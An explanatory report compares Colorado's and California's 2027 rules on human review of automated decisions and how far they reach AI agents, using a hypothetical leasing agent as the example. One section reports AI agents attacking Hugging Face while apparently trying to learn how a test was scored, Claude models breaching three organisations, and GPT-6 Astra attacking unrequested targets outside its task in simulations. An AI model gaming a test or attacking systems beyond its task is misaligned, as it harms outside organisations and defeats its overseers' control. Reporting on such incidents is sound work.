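# Human review and appeal rights in US state automated decision laws, and how far they reach AI agents

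## What a right to human review is, and why AI agents test it

A right to human review lets a person ask a human to reconsider a decision that software made or helped to make, and to change it if it was wrong. These decisions concern matters such as jobs, tenancies, loans, school places and medical care. In the United States, state lawmakers and regulators rather than Congress have written such rights for automated decisions, and businesses in Colorado and California must comply with new rules from 1 January 2027.

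Colorado and California both regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking, recommendation or other output that is used in a decision about someone. Colorado includes tools that merely assist a human decision, while California includes only those that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Most duties fall on the deployer, the business or body that uses the technology to make decisions about people. Colorado also places some duties on the developer, which makes or supplies the technology.

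Such rights are easiest to apply when software produces one output about one person and then stops. An AI agent goes on to act on its own output, so the consequences may have reached several people before anyone asks for a review. How much oversight a review can provide by then is unsettled in both states.

### The common sequence

Laws of this kind follow roughly the same order: notice, decision, explanation, request, human review, and new outcome. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, known as the Colorado ADMT Act, contains all six steps.

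A deployer's first duty is to notify people before it lets ADMT materially influence a "consequential decision", Colorado's term for a decision about housing, work, credit, insurance, education, health care or essential public services. A prominent posting or link near the place where people apply is enough, so an applicant may never receive an individual notice. The software's output "materially influences" a decision only if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

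Then the deployer decides. If the person gets what they asked for on ordinary terms, no further steps follow. If the outcome is adverse (a denial, a termination, a reduction or materially worse terms), the deployer must, within thirty days, give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it, and explain the person's rights. It must also offer a simple way to find out more, including the name of the system, who developed it and where the personal data came from.

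The deployer has further duties only if the person asks. It must then explain how to correct wrong personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", offer review by a trained person with authority to override the decision. The right to correction covers only facts. An applicant can challenge a false eviction record but can't require the deployer to correct the low score that the software computed from it. The Attorney General's adopted rules also set out when a company can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

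The Act is least detailed on the last step, the new outcome. The reviewer can approve, modify or override the decision, but the Act sets no deadline for the review and does not suspend the decision in the meantime. This may matter little for a loan, which the lender can still approve a few days later, but it matters a great deal for an apartment that has gone to somebody else.

California combines the same elements differently and requires more of the explanation at the start. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the two regimes. A Californian business must give notice before or when it collects the personal information. The notice must describe how the automated decision-making technology (ADMT) works, what part a human plays and what happens to people who opt out. After a decision, a person can ask for the output and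 how the business used it. California has no separate right to human review. People can opt out of ADMT, but a business can generally refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

### Where the right comes from

The right to an explanation is older than the right to human review, and comes from American credit law. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, a creditor that turns down an applicant has had to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives the creditor thirty days from a completed application to do so. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone who refuses a person based on a consumer report to name the agency that supplied it and tell the person about the right to dispute errors. These adverse action notices give people the reasons for a refusal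 and a way to correct bad data, but neither statute requires the creditor to reconsider the decision.

Under Colorado's Act, a creditor whose federal notice already contains what the Act requires does not have to send a second one. This exception covers only credit decisions. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of a screening report also has duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the Colorado Act has no equivalent exception for landlords.

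The right to human review has a European source, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

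Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that puts a person somewhere in the process can argue that it no longer applies. The article does not state how much that person has to do. California's rules also stop applying when there is enough human involvement, but they define what counts. According to the law firm Taft's *Reminder* (2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision.

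Colorado combined the American and European approaches in SB 24-205, the 2024 Colorado Act, which required an explanation after an adverse decision and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. It never took effect. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he urged legislators to improve it before it did. Two attempts to rewrite it failed, and in August 2025 legislators instead moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Colorado Politics' *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room* (2025). Sponsors introduced a replacement bill on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 on 7 May and the House by 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

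The new Act leaves out several requirements, which the law firm Jones Walker lists in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026): the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the deployer's risk management programme, the annual impact assessment and the duty to report to the Attorney General within 90 days. The programme and the assessment would have made companies examine a system whether or not anyone complained. Without them, finding a faulty system depends much more on how many of the people it turned down ask for a review.

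### From a scoring tool to an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The tools may be an email account, a payment system, a database or another company's ordering page. An agent differs from other software because it uses its output to choose its next action. A scoring tool, for example, hands its output to a person and stops.

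A hypothetical company manages several thousand apartments in Denver and Sacramento. It gives an AI agent the goal of filling vacancies with tenants who meet its criteria, and access to the application portal, the leasing system, email and an account with a tenant screening firm. On a Monday morning somebody applies for a two-bedroom apartment. The agent reads the application, orders a screening report and finds an eviction case in it. The case belongs to another person with the same name. Within minutes, without any employee reviewing its work, the agent emails a refusal and offers the apartment to the next person in the queue, who signs the lease on Tuesday.

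Now suppose the company had bought a scoring tool instead. The tool reads the same application and faulty report and returns a score of 41 out of 100. A leasing clerk sees the score next to the application, and it has no effect on the applicant until the clerk acts. The clerk might reject the applicant on the score alone, and then the result is no better. But the clerk might also notice that the eviction happened in a city where the applicant never lived, or call to ask about it.

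Colorado's law reaches both versions. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) summarises the adopted rules as recognising that a tool may materially influence a decision both when the person deciding reviews its output and when the output settles the matter without meaningful human involvement. The firm's example is an employer whose software ranks several hundred applicants and whose manager mostly interviews those at the top. In California, the scoring tool falls outside the ADMT rules if the clerk meets the human involvement test, but the agent can't be excluded this way because no human is involved.

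Both states cover housing decisions. Colorado's list includes the lease or purchase of residential real estate, and California's includes decisions to provide or deny housing. Only California's rules depend on the size of the business, because they apply only to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is covered if it meets any of three tests: annual gross revenue above roughly $28 million, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The hypothetical company exceeds the revenue threshold. A landlord with a dozen apartments in Sacramento probably meets none of the tests, so its applicants would have no rights under California's rules, whatever its agent did. The same landlord in Denver would have to comply with Colorado's law.

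Timing can also be a problem, as the Denver example shows. The Colorado statute allows thirty days for the explanation. If it arrives on the last day, another tenant will have held the lease for about four weeks before the applicant learns what part the agent played.

### Before, during or after

"Human oversight" can mean a person controlling an agent at any of three points. These points differ in who benefits, what the person can see, and what is still possible when that person steps in.

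A prior human decision means that a person decides before the outcome takes effect. In the example, the agent could read the application and order the report, but an employee would have to decide on the refusal before it went out. This would protect every applicant, including those who would never have thought of complaining. But an employee would have to spend time on each application, and the company would lose much of the speed it bought the agent for. The safeguard is also easy to weaken, because an employee can approve two hundred refusals in an hour by giving each one very little thought.

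Monitoring is a different kind of human control, in which the agent acts by itself while an employee follows its log or receives alerts and can halt it. One employee can cover many apartments this way and may notice patterns that no single file would reveal, such as a jump in refusals after the screening firm changes the format of its reports. Individual mistakes are harder to catch, because the false eviction record looks like a genuine one and the refusal goes out within minutes. Colorado's Act requires developers to give deployers instructions for monitoring, where applicable, but does not expressly require deployers to monitor.

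After-the-fact review begins only if the affected person asks for it once a decision has been made. It leaves out everyone who missed the explanation, did not understand it or had already found somewhere else to live. The reviewer has one advantage over a colleague who steps in earlier, because the applicant is now taking part and knows at once that the eviction belongs to somebody else. An employee reading the file on Monday could not have known that for certain. But by day thirty-five there is a tenant in the apartment, which limits what the reviewer can do with that knowledge.

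A company can combine these controls. For example, it can let the agent order reports freely, require an employee to decide on each refusal, and offer a review to anyone who objects. Of these three, Colorado's statute gives the individual a right only to the review. California's rules leave more of the choice to the business, which can involve a person early enough to fall outside the ADMT rules, let people opt out of the technology, or keep the agent and offer an appeal afterwards.

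### The legal position in December 2026

Colorado's rules went through several versions in 2026, and summaries of the earlier ones still circulate. The Attorney General's office filed a first draft on 11 August and took comments until 26 October, according to its page on the *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. An interim draft followed on 6 October. The Department of Law adopted the rules in the second half of November. As of 27 November, they still needed a formal opinion from the Attorney General and filing with the Secretary of State, and would become final twenty days after publication, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

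A lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay enforcement beyond the date the law takes effect. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) points out that a court order in that case restrains the Attorney General for a period but does not invalidate the statute. Deployers therefore still have to comply from 1 January. California's position is simpler. The state's Office of Administrative Law has approved the regulations, and the later date for ADMT gives businesses time to prepare, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*.

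| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Colorado ADMT Act (SB 26-189), signed 14 May 2026 | ADMT regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| Start | Decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 | Compliance due from 1 January 2027 |
| State of the regulations | Adopted in November 2026; final steps still outstanding on 27 November | Approved and final |
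| Route to a human | Review on request after an adverse outcome | Opt-out, or a human appeal in its place |
| Enforcement | Attorney General only; barred for violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI may file within 28 days of the rules' adoption | California Privacy Protection Agency and the state Attorney General |

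## Which actions by an AI agent are covered

A person can request a human review only if the law covers what the agent did. Colorado and California both define the technology and list the areas of life their laws cover, but they differ on how much the technology must contribute to the outcome. Agents make these tests harder to apply because a single task can involve many actions. The leasing agent in the Denver example ordered a report, sent a refusal and offered the apartment to someone else, and the law may treat each action differently.

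### Colorado's test

Colorado's Act applies only if the software processes personal data and its output concerns an individual. An agent that reads rental applications clearly meets this condition, but one that reorders cleaning supplies does not.

The output must also contribute to a consequential decision. The Act defines this as a "decision, determination, or action" about a person that relates to their access, eligibility, selection or compensation in one of seven fields. Decisions about price and other terms also count if they are likely to limit or delay the person's access.

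The word "action" matters for agents because, without it, a company could argue that software which cancels a booking or lets an application lapse has not decided anything. The Act defines an adverse outcome, which triggers the right to request a review, as a "decision" that denies, ends or restricts something, without mentioning actions. A company relying on that omission would probably have a weak case, because the right applies to an adverse outcome that results from a consequential decision, and that term includes actions.

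The last condition is that the output materially influences the decision, for instance by scoring people or limiting the options. Clerical and incidental uses do not count. An agent that refuses a tenant by itself meets this condition because its output is the whole decision.

Some of an agent's earlier steps may meet it too. Suppose the leasing agent orders a deeper background check on some applicants but not on others, and an employee then chooses the tenant. The agent has changed what the employee knows about each applicant, even though it hasn't refused anyone, and the statute includes outputs that "meaningfully" alter how a decision is made.

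The Colorado Act protects anyone, resident or not, when a business evaluates their access to an opportunity in the state, so it covers a Texan who applies for the Denver apartment. California's rules protect only California residents, so the same Texan would have no rights under them after a refusal in Sacramento.

### California's test

California's rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making and the business uses it for a significant decision. Taft lists five fields in which a decision to provide or deny something counts as significant. Software that only influences a person's decision is not covered, so California has no separate test of how much influence an output had.

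The California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2024 proposal would have covered more than the final rules. It included technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, which would have brought in many scoring tools. After public comments, the agency changed its definitions of both ADMT and significant decision, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). Businesses wanted a similar narrowing in Colorado, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected that the definitions were broader than those in California, Connecticut and the EU.

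"Provide or deny" is also narrower than Colorado's wording. Suppose an AI agent accepts a housing applicant but demands twice the usual deposit. In Colorado, materially worse terms can be an adverse outcome if they are likely to limit the person's access compared with similar applicants. In California, the business could reply that it provided the housing, and the applicant would have to argue that the deposit was so high that it amounted to a denial.

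### The fields on each list

Both lists include education, employment, housing, financial services and health care. Colorado's also includes insurance, essential government services and public benefits, although insurers and many health bodies have separate exemptions.

California's list includes opportunities for independent contractors, while Colorado's includes only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. If a delivery company's AI agent turns down a freelance driver, the driver may therefore have rights in California but has none under the Colorado Act.

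Colorado's Act covers public benefits but may not bind the government agencies that provide them. Most duties fall on deployers, and the Act defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" that deploys covered technology. The definition does not mention state or county agencies, so it is unclear whether a benefits office would have to offer a review after its AI agent stopped someone's payments. A private contractor that ran the system for the office might fit the definition more easily.

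### What a human in the process changes

A business can keep its software outside California's ADMT rules by having an employee who meets the human involvement test make each decision. The business then owes the applicant no notice, opt-out, explanation or appeal under those rules, even if the employee makes a mistake.

This gives businesses a reason to involve people early, which may prevent some errors. But each business judges for itself whether its employees are involved enough. An employee who approves two hundred refusals in an hour is unlikely to meet the test, but the applicants would have trouble finding out, because a business that believes it is outside the rules does not send them a notice.

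Coverage also depends on which cases the agent passes to an employee. Suppose an agent sorts 300 job applications and passes 20 to a recruiter, who reads them all carefully. The recruiter's work could meet the human involvement test for those 20. But nobody looked at the other 280, so the agent effectively rejected them, and California's rules should apply to those rejections. A business could easily overlook this if it considers only the recruiter's final choice.

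Colorado's law has no "categorical human-review exception", according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The law applies even when an employee reviews every case, if the tool's output is still more than a trivial factor in the outcome. The law firm expects most tools to meet this threshold, since a company would otherwise have little reason to use them.

An employee's work can still matter as evidence in Colorado. If the employee decided independently, the output may not have affected the outcome, in which case it had no material influence. Much of the argument over Colorado's rules concerned how a company could prove this.

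### The dispute over Colorado's presumption

The Act lets the Attorney General clarify material influence through rules, including presumptions. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), many people who commented before drafting began asked for such rules, and the department put forward two possible standards in August.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes a presumption that both standards contained. It covered outputs that limited the options, set a threshold or assessed a person, for example with a score or recommendation. The output had to concern the individual in question and be consistent with the final outcome. The decision-maker also had to have reviewed the output, or someone had to have used it to screen the information the decision-maker saw.

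A company could rebut the presumption under either standard, but would need a different amount of evidence of independent human judgement for each. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, predicted companies would find the second standard easier to satisfy.

The department chose the second standard for its October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed that choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Under the draft, a company could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information, or by producing other evidence from the time of the decision. It could also point to a fixed cut-off that it applied consistently, such as a landlord's rule of refusing everyone whose income is less than three times the rent. Even if an agent did the arithmetic,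 the landlord's rule would determine the result.

The presumption was still broad. The National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example in the October draft about software that scores employees for promotion. The presumption applied even if the manager also interviewed every candidate and reviewed their files. It also applied to a tool that ranked applicants without scoring them. An employer could not avoid responsibility by getting its shortlist from a staffing firm's AI tool, but it could arrange for the firm to help it comply.

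The Chamber objected most strongly to the condition that the output be "consistent with the outcome". A loan officer might study an application, conclude that the applicant can't afford the loan, and then look at the software's score, which is also low. The presumption applies even though the officer would have refused the loan anyway. It would not apply if the score were high and the officer still refused. An accurate tool's output will match a competent officer's decision more often than a poor tool's will, so a lender with better software would face the presumption more often.

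Crenshaw argued that the condition therefore "penalizes accuracy" and confuses correlation with causation. The Chamber also feared that companies would lose their incentive to have people review outputs. It wanted the department to drop the condition and look instead at the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work. It also asked the department to confirm that software that only applies fixed rules set by humans is not covered technology.

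The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposals a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, repeated this concern at the hearing on 26 October. The concern was about the draft rules generally and did not specifically address the Chamber's point about accuracy. Some participants at the hearing supported the presumption for certain types of output, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

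The Chamber is right that agreement between a tool and a person does not prove influence. But a presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and the company has nearly all of it. A rejected applicant cannot know whether the loan officer looked at the score before or after reading the file. Even the officer may not know how much the score mattered, because it is hard to judge a file afresh after seeing a score of 41 out of 100. A lender could reduce the problem by having officers record their own conclusion before they open the score. That record would probably have helped rebut the presumption under the October draft.

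The adopted rules' effect on this dispute is less clear. According to Barnes & Thornburg, an output may count when the decision-maker reviews it or when someone uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information under consideration. The firm's summary does not mention the "consistent with the outcome" condition, so it does not show whether the department kept, changed or removed that condition. The firm advises employers to document how managers evaluate outputs, in case they later have to show that a decision was independent. This suggests that such evidence still counts under the adopted rules.

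The dispute has little effect on agents that act alone, because there is no employee whose independence the company could prove. The filtering provision matters more for agents that prepare cases for people. An agent may search several databases, discard most of what it finds and give an employee a two-page file. An employee who can reject the agent's recommendation still can't easily consider a document the agent left out.

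### Activities that Colorado excludes

Colorado also excludes several activities that agents commonly perform, including routine scheduling, administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management. These exclusions apply only when the activity is low-stakes or routine and does not materially influence someone's access, eligibility or terms in a covered field.

The effect of the work therefore matters more than its name. An agent might sort rental applications into different queues. If employees process all the queues at the same speed, this is administrative routing. But if the agent sends applicants with irregular incomes to a queue that employees open once a week, most of the apartments they applied for may be rented before anyone reads their applications. The company could then no longer safely describe the agent's work as routine, even though the agent only moved files.

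A related exclusion covers tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. The word "solely" limits its use for agents. An agent that drafts a refusal for an employee may qualify, but one that also sends the refusal has gone beyond drafting. A summary noting that an applicant has moved four times in three years presents information. If it adds that the applicant is likely to leave early, that is a prediction, and the exclusion does not protect a prediction that materially influences the outcome.

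The fraud prevention exclusion is wider. It covers "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity verification and monitoring, whether or not the activity affects someone's access to a covered field. Suppose the leasing agent refuses an applicant because it flags a payslip as a possible forgery. Checking the payslip is fraud prevention, but refusing the apartment is a housing decision, and the Act does not make clear whether the exclusion covers the refusal. If it does, an honest applicant with an unusual payslip has no right under the Act to have a person look at it.

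The Act has a similar exclusion for cybersecurity. An agent that protects an online application portal might lock out a genuine applicant who logs in from abroad on the last day to apply. The applicant loses the chance to apply, but the company can argue that the Act does not apply because the lockout was a cybersecurity activity.

The exclusion covers a general chat system only if nobody has contracted, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and it is subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits such use. A policy written by the model's provider is therefore not enough by itself. If a property company connects a general chat model to its leasing system and instructs it to choose tenants, the company has configured it for consequential decisions and loses the exclusion.

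Barnes & Thornburg warn that a single hiring manager can also create obligations for an employer by ranking applicants with a public tool such as ChatGPT, and that recruiters may use such tools without their employer's knowledge. In any case, the exclusion describes technology that communicates with consumers to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate content, and an agent that signs leases or moves money does more than communicate.

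### Five actions compared

In the table, the California business is assumed to be large enough to fall under the state's privacy law, and an agent is assumed to act without human approval unless the entry mentions a person.

| Action by the agent | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a tenant | Covered | Covered |
| Ranking job applicants | Covered if the ranking materially influences who gets the job, even if a manager chooses | Covered where no qualified person considers the applicant; otherwise generally outside the rules |
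| Freezing an account for suspected fraud | Probably excluded as fraud prevention | Uncertain; depends on whether the freeze denies a financial service |
| Rescheduling an appointment | Excluded unless the change materially affects access to a covered field | Outside the rules unless the change amounts to a denial |
| Entering an outside computer system without permission | Not covered | Not covered |

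**Declining a tenant.** Only the refusal gives the applicant rights. Ordering a screening report is a procedural step, and offering the apartment to the next person is a decision in that person's favour. In Colorado, the refused applicant can ask the company to reconsider the refusal, but the definitions do not give them a separate right to challenge the offer to somebody else. An agent can refuse one applicant and make an offer to another within a minute, so the lack of a right to challenge the offer may decide whether a review gets the refused applicant the apartment.

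**Ranking job applicants.** An applicant ranked 200th out of 300 may learn of the ranking only through the notices. In Colorado, the employer owes that applicant an explanation if the ranking materially influenced the rejection. In California, two applicants for the same job can have different rights under the ADMT rules. An applicant whose file a qualified recruiter properly considered may have none, while one whom the agent removed before that review may have some.

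**Freezing an account for suspected fraud.** A freeze can stop someone from paying rent or buying food, so it may do more harm than refusing a credit card. Financial services are on Colorado's list, and PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, so automated decisions about existing accounts can fall within the Act. But a freeze for suspected fraud probably falls under the exclusion, which leaves the customer to rely on the bank's own complaints process or on other laws. The exclusion might no longer apply if the agent kept the account frozen after the suspicion had been cleared up, for instance because the customer owed the bank money, since the reason for the freeze would then be debt collection.

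California does not list fraud prevention as a general exception to its definition of a significant decision. The customer would still have to show that the freeze was a decision to deny a financial service, which is easier to argue if the freeze lasts a month than if the bank lifts it after an hour.

**Rescheduling an appointment.** An agent that moves an apartment viewing from Tuesday to Thursday has done routine scheduling, since the applicant can still rent the apartment. But if the agent knows that another applicant will sign the lease on Wednesday, the change has much the same effect as a refusal. Colorado's exclusion would then be hard to rely on, provided that the agent's output about the applicant caused the change. In California, the applicant would have to persuade the regulator that moving the appointment amounted to a decision to deny housing. In either state, the applicant may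 not realise that there is anything to contest, because a message about a new viewing time does not look like a rejection.

### Agents that enter other organisations' systems

Unauthorised access is a different kind of action, because the affected organisation has usually not applied for anything. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

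Hugging Face could not have requested a review under either state's rules, because these rights belong to individuals and Hugging Face is a company. It also had no decision to appeal, since OpenAI had not refused it a loan, a lease or anything else.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The organisations were in the same position as Hugging Face. If one of the systems held records about customers or employees, those people would be individuals and might count as consumers. But entering a system that contains someone's records is not a decision about that person's job, home or credit. The people affected might have claims under privacy or data breach laws, but they could not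 ask Anthropic to reconsider an outcome.

In the third case, which had no victims, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Testing can therefore reveal dangerous behaviour when nobody has been harmed and nobody is in a position to complain, although these simulated results do not show how often the released model would behave this way.

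An intrusion could still lead to a decision that the laws cover. Suppose an agent breaks into a tenant screening firm's database and changes an eviction record, and a Denver landlord's software later refuses an applicant because of it. The applicant could ask the landlord for a review, and the reviewer might reverse the refusal. The reviewer would have no authority over the agent or the company that ran it.

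## Colorado: human review after an adverse outcome

Colorado first gave people a right to human review in SB 24-205, the 2024 Colorado Act. If an AI system made an adverse consequential decision about someone, or was a substantial factor in one, the deployer had to offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The only exception was for appeals that were not in the person's best interest, for example because a delay might endanger their life or safety.

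Nobody used this clause, because legislators scrapped the Act before it took effect, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*.

The clause in the 2024 Colorado Act would have left a deployer little room to refuse human review, because a person can nearly always reread a file, whatever the cost. But the Act did not define human review, so a company might have argued that a clerk's glance at the score was enough. The Colorado ADMT Act sets out what a reviewer must do, but lets a deployer refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable.

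| | 2024 Colorado Act (never took effect) | Colorado ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An adverse decision that an AI system made or was a substantial factor in making | An adverse outcome that ADMT materially influenced |
| Remedy | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Meaningful human review and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable |
| Exception | An appeal that is not in the person's best interest | A review that is not commercially reasonable |
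| Standard for the reviewer | None | Authority, training, primary evidence, information about the system and no defaulting to its output |
| Wrong personal data | A chance to correct data that the system processed | Instructions for requesting and correcting data used in the decision |
| Deadline for the review | None in the statute | None in the statute |
| Pause during the review | None in the statute | None in the statute |

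### Notice, disclosure and correction

People can ask for a review only if they know that software played a part. Colorado therefore required both the advance notice and the thirty-day disclosure to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. The deployer may leave out trade secrets, but must tell the person that it has withheld something.

The Act leaves the details to the Attorney General's rules. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, gives the fullest account of how the department first understood these duties. It is not the adopted text, and its details may have changed by November.

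The August draft required specific reasons for the outcome, so a deployer could not simply refer to its "internal standards or policies". If it relied on a score, it had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one example, a tenant must pay a larger deposit because software scored their risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. The deployer also had to describe what any human reviewer had contributed. The October draft contained similar requirements for scores and reasons, according to the National Law Review.

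A deployer that could not accurately explain why its software had influenced the outcome would have broken the August draft's rules. This is a demanding standard for a company that uses an agent. In the Denver example, where a leasing agent refused an applicant because of another person's eviction, the company would have to trace the refusal to that record. It could let the agent write the explanation, but it would have to make sure the reasons were the real ones.

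The August draft also required deployers, on request, to name each source of the data, including the original source and any intermediary. The applicant would then learn which court and screening firm the eviction record came from, and could look up the case.

The next step is to correct any wrong data. Colorado's general privacy law excludes people acting as employees or job applicants, but the ADMT Act removes that exclusion for corrections, so a rejected job applicant has this right too. Under the August draft, a person could obtain their final score or ranking and every input about them. If the deployer had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's own statement was enough to establish that the data was wrong. The leasing company would probably reply that the screening report was such a document. The applicant would then need proof, such as a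 date of birth that differs from the one in the court file.

The deployer had to correct only its own systems. The screening firm could send the same false record to the next landlord, unless the applicant also disputed it with the firm under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

After a correction, the person could ask the deployer to reconsider. The August draft defined reconsideration as repeating the decision-making process with the correct data. A scoring tool can normally repeat the process in seconds, and any change in the score comes from the corrected fact. An agent may take different steps the second time, such as contacting a former landlord it did not contact before. It might refuse the applicant again for a new reason, and the deployer could not easily tell how much the eviction record had mattered.

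### When a deployer can refuse a review

Section 6-1-1705 requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act does not define. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) said that one purpose of the August draft was to clarify the phrase.

That draft set out seven factors: the type of review needed, the size of the harm, whether the outcome was reversible, how useful the primary evidence would be, the deployer's size and capacity, the cost and feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. No single factor was decisive. The deployer had to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable.

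The August draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the person had suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. A deployer could rebut that presumption by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible, or that the review could not change the outcome.

The last of these grounds could favour companies with fast agents. The leasing company could argue that a review would be pointless because another tenant had already signed the lease. A slower company that still had the apartment could not make this argument. The applicant's best reply is that the adverse outcome was the refusal of the application, which the company could still reverse by offering a different apartment.

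The words "to the extent" suggest that a deployer may sometimes have to provide a more limited review rather than none. The August draft gave three examples of this.

In one example, a property manager's software predicts that a low-income tenant will not pay the rent, and the manager declines to renew the lease. The software counted rental violations but had no record that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence, because checking the software would not help.

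In a variation, all the data is correct and the tenant has always paid on time. The reviewer suspects a fault in the software and has to examine it. If the company can't fix the fault, the reviewer must make a new decision based on the tenant's evidence.

In the last example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, and the software refuses because the shopper's credit score is below the store's threshold. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and can stop without looking at the underlying evidence.

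This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires a reviewer to consider relevant and available primary evidence. It may do little harm when software applies a fixed threshold to an accurate credit score. With an agent, a reviewer who takes the same approach could miss the mistake altogether. The leasing agent did what the company wanted when it ordered a report, found an eviction and refused the applicant. A reviewer could conclude that it had worked properly, unless the applicant had explained in the request that the eviction was somebody else's.

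The adopted rules have their own grounds for declining a request, but the PYMNTS summary does not list them. The August draft's factors show what the department considered, but a deployer should check the adopted text before using them to refuse a request.

The August draft also let a deployer decline any request under section 6-1-1705 if it could not confirm the person's identity after reasonable efforts. The deployer could also refuse a data or correction request if it had a documented, good-faith belief that the request was fraudulent or abusive.

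### What the reviewer has to do

Section 6-1-1701(15) defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority over the decision, consider primary evidence, have enough information to understand the system's output and avoid defaulting to it. A reviewer can meet these requirements fairly easily when the software has produced one score, but each becomes harder to meet when an agent has taken dozens of steps.

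Suppose the leasing agent's log for the refused applicant has sixty entries. Among other things, the agent ordered the screening report, matched the eviction case to the applicant by name, set aside a former landlord's reference as out of date and sent the refusal.

The deployer must designate a reviewer who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer needs access to the leasing system as well as a suitable job title. If only the agent and a software administrator can change an application's status, the reviewer depends on the administrator to carry out their decision. The August draft added that upper management must not steer the reviewer, and that the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The statute requires authority only over the consequential decision, so the reviewer need not be able to reverse all the agent's other actions.

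The statute does not require the reviewer to be independent of whoever made the first decision. The August draft required this "whenever feasible". Under that draft, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. But when an agent decides alone, there is no human decision-maker to exclude. Read literally, the draft would let the employee who wrote the agent's instructions review its refusals, though that employee may be reluctant to find fault with them. The October draft allowed both internal and external reviewers, according to the National Law Review. Allowing external reviewers could help a small landlord who has no suitable colleague.

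Primary evidence means the original material rather than the software's assessment of it. For the refused applicant, it would include the court file and the former landlord's reference. This requirement matters more with an agent because its summary may leave out the reference.

The reviewer must consider only "available" evidence. If the agent read a web page without saving a copy, the page may have changed by the time of the review. For at least three years, deployers must keep records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The statute's examples include software version numbers and change logs, but not a record of each step an agent took. A company that wants its reviews to withstand scrutiny would be wise to keep that record too.

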